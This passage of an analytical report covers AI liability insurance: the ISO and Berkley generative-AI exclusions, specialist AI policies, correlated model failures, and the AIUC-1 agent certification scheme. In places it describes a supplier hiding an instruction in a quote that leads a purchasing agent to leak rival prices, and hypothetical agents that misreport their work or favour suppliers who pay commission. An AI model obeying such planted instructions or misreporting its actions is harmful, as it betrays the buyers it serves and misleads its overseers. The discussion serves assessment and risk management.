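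This is an argument for insuring vendors rather than buyers. A vendor's liability insurer pays for harm the vendor causes, so the vendor gains nothing by inflating the bill. The insurer can also inspect more. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that health insurers rarely know which products their customers use, whereas a manufacturer's liability insurer collects details about design, suppliers and quality checks. An AI vendor's insurer could likewise ask for test results and update records, which a buyer's insurer would struggle to get.

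Insuring the vendor does not solve the problem of unnoticed failures. In the warranty example, if buyers can prove only a tenth of the failures, the bad vendor's claims come to 80 cents more per task than the good vendor's. An insurer that sets premiums from past claims would charge the bad vendor about that much more, but the bad vendor saves $2 per task by running a worse agent. The insurer would have to test the agents itself to charge a premium that reflects the real difference between them.

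### The exclusions for generative AI

Most ordinary business policies do not mention AI, a situation insurers call "silent AI". A policy that covers injuries to customers may also cover one caused by an AI system, even though nobody considered AI when setting the price. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a study that found that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which can lead to disputes.

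Insurers now have an easy way to address AI in policies that don't mention it. Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for AI became available for general liability policies, which cover claims that a business injured someone, damaged their property or, for example, libelled them in an advertisement.

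| ISO form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

If the manufacturer's agent ordered boxes with an unsafe coating and customers fell ill, general liability insurance would normally cover their claims. With the first form attached to the policy, the insurer could refuse to pay because an AI system had chosen the boxes. The exclusion makes no difference if the agent overpays, since general liability insurance doesn't cover a company's losses from its own bad bargains.

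The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors, people who manage benefit plans, and errors and omissions, meaning claims that professional or technical work was faulty. The last is the cover an AI vendor is most likely to need when a customer complains. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" and so could include a spam filter. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to spot content that someone else made with AI.

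Insurers and policyholders will probably litigate how much AI must contribute to a loss before an exclusion applies. Both ISO's and Berkley's exclusions use the phrase "arising out of", and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate and did everything else without it might find a later claim excluded. A small consulting firm that made Deloitte's mistake with AI-generated citations might lose cover for the whole report. Jones Day, which advises policyholders, notes that courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, but as of July 2026 no leading case had tested these exclusions.

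### How many insurers use them

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. These records are regulatory filings, although the headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), makes them sound like policies. One filing can apply to thousands of policies, or to none if the insurer never attaches the exclusion.

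By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's AI exclusion forms or their own versions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions this year, and cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of requests. But in July Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were using them. Some may be holding back because customers can switch to another insurer.

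Insurers can also reduce cover without adding a clause that has AI in its title. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes insurers narrowing definitions or changing a policy's basic wording, which customers may discover only when they make a claim. A business may also be left without cover if its cyber insurer treats an agent's mistake as a professional error and its professional liability insurer excludes anything to do with AI. Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, mainly for data breaches and fraud rather than bad advice.

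Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk they don't understand may refuse to cover the customer at all. But John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

CSIS says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". They exclude the risk instead of setting conditions for covering it, because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards exist. CSIS fears that many businesses will treat uninsurable uses of AI as if they were illegal. That seems too strong as a general prediction, because companies used computers for decades before most had cyber insurance. It is more plausible in industries where customers refuse to hire an uninsured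 supplier.

An exclusion helps quality by giving a business a strong reason to check its agent's work, since the business has to pay for the agent's mistakes itself. But the exclusion doesn't help the business choose which agent to buy, and a small business may be unable to pay the people its agent harms.

### Policies written for AI

Specialist insurers have started to sell what the others exclude:

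| Policy | What it is for | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure, sold with Mosaic | AI that misses a stated performance standard | 15 million euros or dollars |
| Armilla's AI liability policy | Claims over model errors, hallucinations and failures of AI agents | $25 million |
| Coalition's deepfake endorsement | The cost of responding to faked audio or video | Not stated |

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Usually, the vendor guarantees its customers a certain level of performance and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports that claims depend on measured performance, so they need no long investigation. For example, a vendor might guarantee that its fraud detector will classify 95% of a million payments correctly. If the detector classifies only 93% correctly and the vendor owes its customers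 €10 for each extra error, the insurer would cover €200,000.

This avoids the main weakness of the older cyber warranties, which required customers to prove how an attacker got in, but it requires a reliable way to count errors. A bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent because its customers complain. The food manufacturer gets no similar reports of which suppliers its agent should have picked. An insurer could guarantee that a purchasing agent contacts at least eight suppliers per order, but this would not guarantee that the agent chooses a good one.

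Armilla's policy is closer to ordinary liability insurance. Armilla launched it in April 2025 with the backing of several insurers at Lloyd's, including Chaucer and Axis Capital. In January 2026, it raised the limit to $25 million per organisation and extended cover for autonomous agents (Armilla, 2026). The AI Underwriting Company advertises cover of up to $50 million and ties it to a certificate. Insurers have already used this combination for the voice company ElevenLabs.

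These limits are high for a small vendor but very low for a large developer. According to CSIS, OpenAI's insurance is reportedly capped at around $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that it has to pay itself.

### What insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to map the whole market by comparing 55 threats, such as hallucination, biased decisions and faked voices, with 26 insurance products or exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer claimed to cover the threat, excluded it, or left coverage unclear.

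| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover | 243 | 53% |
| Unclear | 127 | 28% |
| Excludes | 91 | 20% |
| No position found, or not relevant | 969 | – |

This count makes cover look easier to get than it is. Leung and colleagues relied on public material, and if a product page named a threat, they counted it as covered without seeing the contract. They describe the result as an upper limit. The security warranties are a good reason to take that caveat seriously, because they advertise large sums but attach long lists of conditions. The count also gives a specialist policy with a few dozen customers the same weight as a standard form that any US insurer can adopt. ISO's forms account for only three of the 91 exclusions, because Leung and colleagues counted only the threats that the public wording clearly captured.

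The map is more useful for showing gaps. Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covers or excludes one threat, or appears to price it. The threat arises when an agent can see private data, read material from strangers, and send messages. The manufacturer's purchasing agent can do all three, so a supplier could hide an instruction in its quote telling the agent to forward rival suppliers' prices. Filters catch many such attacks but not all, whereas removing any one of the three abilities stops the leak.

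Insurers could sensibly start by requiring a person to approve any message containing another supplier's prices, much as cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication. The usual cyber controls won't be enough. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in that figure, but secure logins don't stop an agent from misreading a delivery clause.

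### Have the AI policies paid any claims?

No paid claim under a specialist AI policy appears to be public. Leung and colleagues give no figures on claims because no insurer publishes them for the products they studied. Armilla's policy is less than two years old and lawsuits are slow, so Armilla may have had few claims to pay. Munich Re has offered aiSure for eight years, but it doesn't publish losses for it separately. Insurers and their customers also tend to settle quietly. The lack of public claims is therefore little evidence of whether the policies are any good, but it means buyers have to choose one without knowing how the insurer treats claims.

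A companion paper compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Fraud using faked audio and video was the most frequent recent threat, yet only three products claimed to cover it. Seven covered model drift, in which a system slowly gets worse as the world changes from what its training data described, although the incident records contained no cases of it.

Drift wouldn't make the news, so a lack of news reports doesn't show that insurers are selling cover for a problem that hardly exists. A company would notice losing $25 million to a faked video call, but it may not notice its agent getting 1% worse each month. Munich Re can insure drift because it measures performance instead of waiting for someone to complain.

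### One faulty model, many claims

Insurance works best when customers have their losses at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If each customer pays an annual premium of $12,000, the insurer collects $12 million a year and expects to pay out $10 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 0.2%, so the premiums and another $8 million in reserve would almost certainly cover the year's claims.

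If instead all 1,000 customers use agents built on the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a bad update breaks that model for everyone, the average loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year with a bad update. It would need 83 years of premiums to cover that loss.

Leung and colleagues consider this the one truly new obstacle to insuring AI. A hurricane also causes many claims at once, but insurers can limit how many houses they cover on one stretch of coast, and they have long records of storms. An AI insurer may not know which model its customers' agents use. If it knew, it could spread its customers evenly over the three model families that dominate the market. The worst single failure would then cost about $333 million instead of $1 billion, though the insurer would face a failure about three times as often.

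The example exaggerates the danger because it assumes a fault affects everyone equally. Agents have different tools and instructions, and a mistake in reading delivery clauses won't hurt a company that uses its agent to answer phones. Relying on a few suppliers can also reduce ordinary losses. Woods and Wolff mention an insurer that found the fewest incidents among customers using Google's office software. They note that concentration may be worthwhile if the supplier is unusually good at security. A model developer can also repair a fault for every customer at once.

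None of the products Leung and colleagues studied covers the combined losses of many insured firms after such a failure. They expect insurers to respond first by limiting the total they will pay after any one model fails. If the insurer in the example set that limit at $50 million, each of its 1,000 customers would get $50,000, or 5% of its loss.

Larger solutions would need money from outside the insurance industry. Insurers already pass on part of their hurricane risk by selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers would need to define the disaster for AI too, and a bond triggered by an outage or a model's withdrawal may not pay out in line with customers' losses. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, modelled on the law for nuclear accidents. Leung and colleagues think a government backstop will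 probably be the last solution to appear. It could absorb the most losses but carries the greatest risk of making insurers and their customers careless, so they would make both bear part of every loss.

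## AIUC-1: certification and insurance for AI agents

An insurer could cover AI agents more confidently if someone tested them before the policy began and kept testing them afterwards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers to do both. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* interviewed two of its co-founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani. When AIUC launched in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described their three-part plan: a written standard called AIUC-1, audits in which testers try to make an agent fail, and insurance priced according to how safe the agent is.

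The scheme has grown quickly. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million. According to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), AIUC launched a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance in October 2026 with the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2. Many buyers already ask vendors for a SOC 2 report, so they may soon see AIUC-1 certificates too.

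### One certification from start to finish

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, explains who does what. (The board is an international body that monitors the financial system.) Suppose the vendor of the food manufacturer's purchasing agent wants a certificate:

1. The vendor picks the agent and an auditor, and they agree on what the audit will cover. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits, also reviews the system's architecture at this stage and looks for early gaps.
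2. The vendor gives the auditor evidence of its controls, such as policies, software settings and logs.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and awkward requests.
4. The auditor reports on the controls.
5. AIUC reviews the auditor's material and the test results, then issues the certificate.
6. AIUC repeats its tests at least every three months, and the vendor goes through a new assessment each year.
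7. The vendor can buy insurance based on the results.

The number of tests varies. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports more than 5,000 simulations modelled on real AI failures. The office-automation company UiPath earned its certificate in March 2026 after tests on more than 2,000 scenarios, according to the wiki page *AIUC-1* on ai-era.pages.dev.

The first step gives the vendor a lot of freedom. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. The vendor of the purchasing agent could certify the part that recommends suppliers and leave out the part that places orders. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but a definition would not stop a vendor from certifying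 only its safest product.

### Who has a certificate and who audits

KPMG's US firm has certified one of its own AI systems, and KPMG names four other certified companies or products: Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. Fin is the customer-service agent with the million-dollar guarantee, Harvey makes software for lawyers, and Cursor and Lovable are coding tools. Lovable is also one of the companies that left Delve. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced its certificate in May. Including ElevenLabs and UiPath, that makes eight certified companies or products, and there are probably others. Since June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, has included AIUC-1 certification in its public registry of providers.

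Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in security, was the first accredited auditor and audited Fieldguide. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of controls, and Sensiba has announced provisional accreditation.

### What counts as passing

The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some describe safeguards that an auditor can check fairly easily. For example, D003, on the tools an agent may use, includes "Enforcing rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use". The purchasing agent's vendor could satisfy this part with a setting that blocks orders above $20,000 and a log of blocked attempts. Under D004, a tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

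Under requirement D002, the vendor must "Appoint expert third-parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months", which in practice means AIUC. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists a report of the test results as the evidence for this requirement. Neither the requirement nor its list of controls sets a maximum error rate. On the wording alone, an agent that invents one answer in 50 could qualify as easily as one that invents one in 5,000, if the vendor documents the results and its response. AIUC may apply a stricter standard when it decides whether to issue the certificate, but a buyer can't tell from the published text.

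Zeltser advises buyers to ask what testing was done for the safety and society requirements, because documentation alone can satisfy some of them. For the risk that someone uses an agent to help build weapons, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model.

The logging requirement doesn't give a buyer everything needed to prove a failure. The vendor must log inputs, processing steps and outputs, but protecting the log against later changes is optional. The requirement also doesn't entitle the buyer to a copy, so the buyer would still need to negotiate for one in the contract.

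### What the tests would find in a purchasing agent

Most of the external tests concern attacks, harmful or invented output, and actions beyond the agent's authority. The next table shows how the published requirements apply to mistakes the purchasing agent might make.

| What the agent does | Most relevant requirement | Would the tests find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a hidden instruction in a quote and forwards rival suppliers' prices | B001, resistance to attack | Probably, if the testers try a similar trick |
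| Places an order above its limit | D004, use of tools | Probably |
| Invents a delivery date | D002, hallucinations | Often, if it happens regularly |
| Reports contacting eleven suppliers but contacts six | C010, which includes deception | Only if the testers compare its report with its actions |
| Prefers suppliers that pay the vendor a commission | C012, additional risks | Only if the vendor has listed this as a risk |
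| Pays 8% too much | None | No |

The tests could therefore protect the manufacturer from some expensive accidents, especially data leaks. They provide much less evidence of whether the agent negotiates well, and the standard does not specifically require the agent to put the buyer's interests first.

C012 could fill part of this gap. It requires quarterly tests for additional high-risk outputs in the vendor's own list of risks. A vendor that earns commissions has a reason not to list "favours suppliers that pay commission", but a large buyer could ask it to. AIUC could then test the agent with pairs of suppliers that differ only in whether they pay commission.

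Thousands of simulations have to cover many kinds of failure, which leaves far fewer tests of each kind. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests of the same kind, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests was below about 0.06%. If the tests were divided equally among 50 kinds of failure, there would be only 100 of each, and a perfect score would show with the same confidence only that the failure rate for any one kind was below about 3%. Neither figure measures how often the agent fails in ordinary work, because the testers choose difficult cases.

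The agent that AIUC tests may also differ from the one the manufacturer uses, because a buyer connects its own data, writes instructions and grants permissions. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a certificate for a provider doesn't show that a particular bank has set up its AI system properly, and recommended that banks also review the system as they use it.

### When the vendor updates the model

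A vendor that updates its agent every two weeks will release about six versions between quarterly tests. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to specify which changes need formal approval, including the choice of model and major changes to the agent's instructions. myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing* lists internal testing before such changes as mandatory, but the published requirements don't include an external test after each update.

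Smaller changes may not trigger even the internal check. The standard gives a 10% change in performance on the vendor's tests as another example of a change that should need approval. An update that cut the share of orders handled correctly from 97% to 88% would fall just below that threshold, but it would quadruple the error rate. The chance of handling twenty orders without a mistake would drop from 54% to about 8%. If the company that develops the underlying model made the change, the agent's vendor might not know there was anything to approve.

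A bad update released at a random time would run for about six weeks on average before the next external test. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a bank should reassess an AI system after many kinds of change, including a new model version, new tools and higher spending limits. Buyers would benefit if the standard required an outside test after such changes, at least of the affected parts. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

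### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes voice agents for customer support and sales, announced in February that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Businesses have deployed more than three million agents on the company's platform.

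TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, lists data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations as covered. If a voice agent did what Air Canada's chatbot did and promised a customer a refund that the business did not offer, the cost might be covered as a hallucination loss, depending on the contract.

The policy's limit, exclusions, exact conditions for payment and insurers do not appear to be public. Coverager's article refers only to "leading insurers". It is also unclear whether a business that uses a voice agent can claim directly or has to pursue ElevenLabs first. A buyer that wants to rely on this policy should ask for the full wording because, as with the security warranties, the headline can leave out a lot.

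The limit matters because one fault could affect many agents at once. If ElevenLabs had the full $50 million in coverage that AIUC advertises, and all its customers shared that limit, a fault affecting all three million agents would leave about $17 per agent. If the fault affected only 500 agents, up to $100,000 would be available for each, which might be enough.

### How much AIUC loses when an agent fails

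AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser considers this combination the most serious concern about the scheme, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC can earn more by passing more vendors, much as credit-rating agencies had a reason to please the issuers who paid them. Vendors also choose their auditors, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The audit firm Schellman answers that it only assesses its clients and doesn't sell them advice. That removes one conflict of interest, but Schellman still has a reason to please clients so that they hire it again.

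A vendor can look for a lenient auditor to check its paperwork, but the benefit is limited because AIUC does the technical testing whichever auditor the vendor picks. The result therefore depends heavily on AIUC's incentives.

AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would directly lose money when certified agents cause losses. The strength of this argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC's stake as commission plus contingent commission, a bonus insurers pay if claims stay low. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in how buyers see AIUC, but its description fits a company that arranges insurance using other firms' capital.

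Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 a year from certifying a weak agent, after its own costs, and $30,000 in commission on the agent's insurance. Suppose also that the insurer pays AIUC a $1 million bonus in any year without a large claim, and that this agent has a 5% chance of causing one in a given year. Certifying the agent would bring in $80,000 a year and cost an average of $50,000 in lost bonuses, so AIUC would profit. If AIUC also had to pay a tenth of the claim, say $1 million of a $10 million claim, its average cost would rise to $100,000 and it would do better to refuse.

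The example leaves out AIUC's reputation, which may matter more than the bonus. AIUC is young and hopes to certify most of the industry, so it could lose a lot of future business if an agent it certified caused a scandal. The insurer also has a strong incentive to check AIUC's tests, and to stop working with AIUC if they prove unreliable, because the weak agent in the example would cost it an average of $500,000 a year in claims. No insurer had such a reason to check TRUSTe's seal. But AIUC's insurer could also protect itself by lowering the coverage limit or adding exclusions, which would not improve the tests.

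The founders' argument mostly does not apply to vendors that buy no insurance, because AIUC pays no claim and loses no bonus if an uninsured vendor's agent fails. The insurance is optional, and the number of certified vendors that have bought it does not appear to be public.

Even if AIUC paid every claim itself, it would have little financial reason to test for losses that never lead to claims, such as three years of overpriced boxes. Insurance can therefore make a certifier stricter about data leaks without giving it much reason to check whether the agent serves the buyer.

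The case for having insurers judge AI risks is stronger when their own money is at stake. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of auditors chosen by AI developers, because insurers would back their risk assessments with their own capital. AIUC's scheme only partly follows this model, since the insurance is voluntary and AIUC, which runs the tests, may not be the one that pays claims. AIUC could make a simple improvement by publishing the share of each claim it pays.

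### Do premiums follow the test results?

AIUC's insurance is supposed to cost less for safer agents. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiled the company, says the price is based on the audit. AIUC does not appear to have published a price list, a formula or premiums for agents with different audit results, so buyers can't tell whether good results cut a vendor's premium by half or by 3%.

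If premiums do follow the results closely, they contain information that the certificate leaves out, because a vendor that barely passes gets the same certificate as one that passes easily. Suppose two similar purchasing agents each have $5 million of cover on identical terms, and one vendor pays $60,000 a year while the other pays $150,000. The insurer evidently expects more claims from the second. Buyers could learn from the difference if vendors disclosed their premiums, although a higher premium can also mean that a vendor has more customers.

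Using the same tester for every agent creates a further problem for insurers. If AIUC's tests miss an attack, every certified agent might be vulnerable to it, and many vendors could file claims in the same month. AIUC acknowledged a version of this risk when it told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". An insurer could reduce the risk by paying a second firm to test a random sample of certified agents with methods AIUC doesn't know in advance, much as the engineering colleges repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

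### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether a vendor assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and corrects problems. The certificate covers these procedures, not how well a particular agent behaves.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | A specified agent | The organisation's system for managing AI |
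| Publisher of the standard | AIUC | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC |
| Who accredits the auditors | AIUC | Outside accreditation bodies |
| Who issues the certificate | AIUC | The certification body that did the audit |
| Who chooses the auditor | The vendor | The vendor |

ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage over AIUC-1 because outside bodies accredit its certifiers, while nobody outside AIUC has a comparable role in approving AIUC-1's auditors. In the United States, the accreditation board ANAB decides which firms are competent to issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and it approved the first in September 2024. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the equivalent body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four firms by this September. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. ISO says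 that auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge and clear rules for their assessments.

But an outside accreditor doesn't change what the certificate covers. The purchasing agent's vendor could have an excellent procedure for reviewing complaints about overpayment and never receive a complaint, because no customer notices. Zeltser recommends asking for two certificates, one for the agent and one for the management around it. That is reasonable for a buyer worried about security, but even with both, the manufacturer still wouldn't know whether it was paying too much for boxes.

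### What nobody has measured yet

Buyers can look up the requirements, a history of changes to them and the names of some certified companies. The following do not appear to be public:

- how many vendors applied, and how many AIUC refused
- how many certificates AIUC has suspended or withdrawn
- how often agents fail the first round of tests, and how often they fail a quarterly retest
- how often certified agents cause incidents, compared with similar uncertified ones
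- how many insurance claims vendors or their customers have made, and how many the insurers paid.

The scheme is less than two years old and the ElevenLabs policy is ten months old, so the lack of reported claims is not surprising. The lack of reported refusals could mean that AIUC helps weak vendors fix their agents until they pass, which would be useful, or that it rarely turns anyone away. TRUSTe published a figure for applicants who did not earn its seal, and AIUC could do the same without naming anyone.

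Without waiting for AIUC's data, a researcher could give disguised tasks to certified and uncertified agents and compare the two groups, as Edelman did for TRUSTe's seal. If half of the tasks went to certified agents, about 1,800 independent tasks would usually be enough to tell a 2.5% failure rate from a 5% one. Tasks given to the same agent tend to succeed or fail together, so the study would need more tasks than this, spread over many agents. For purchasing agents, some tasks could include a slightly worse supplier that pays commission, to test whether certified agents are more loyal than uncertified ones.
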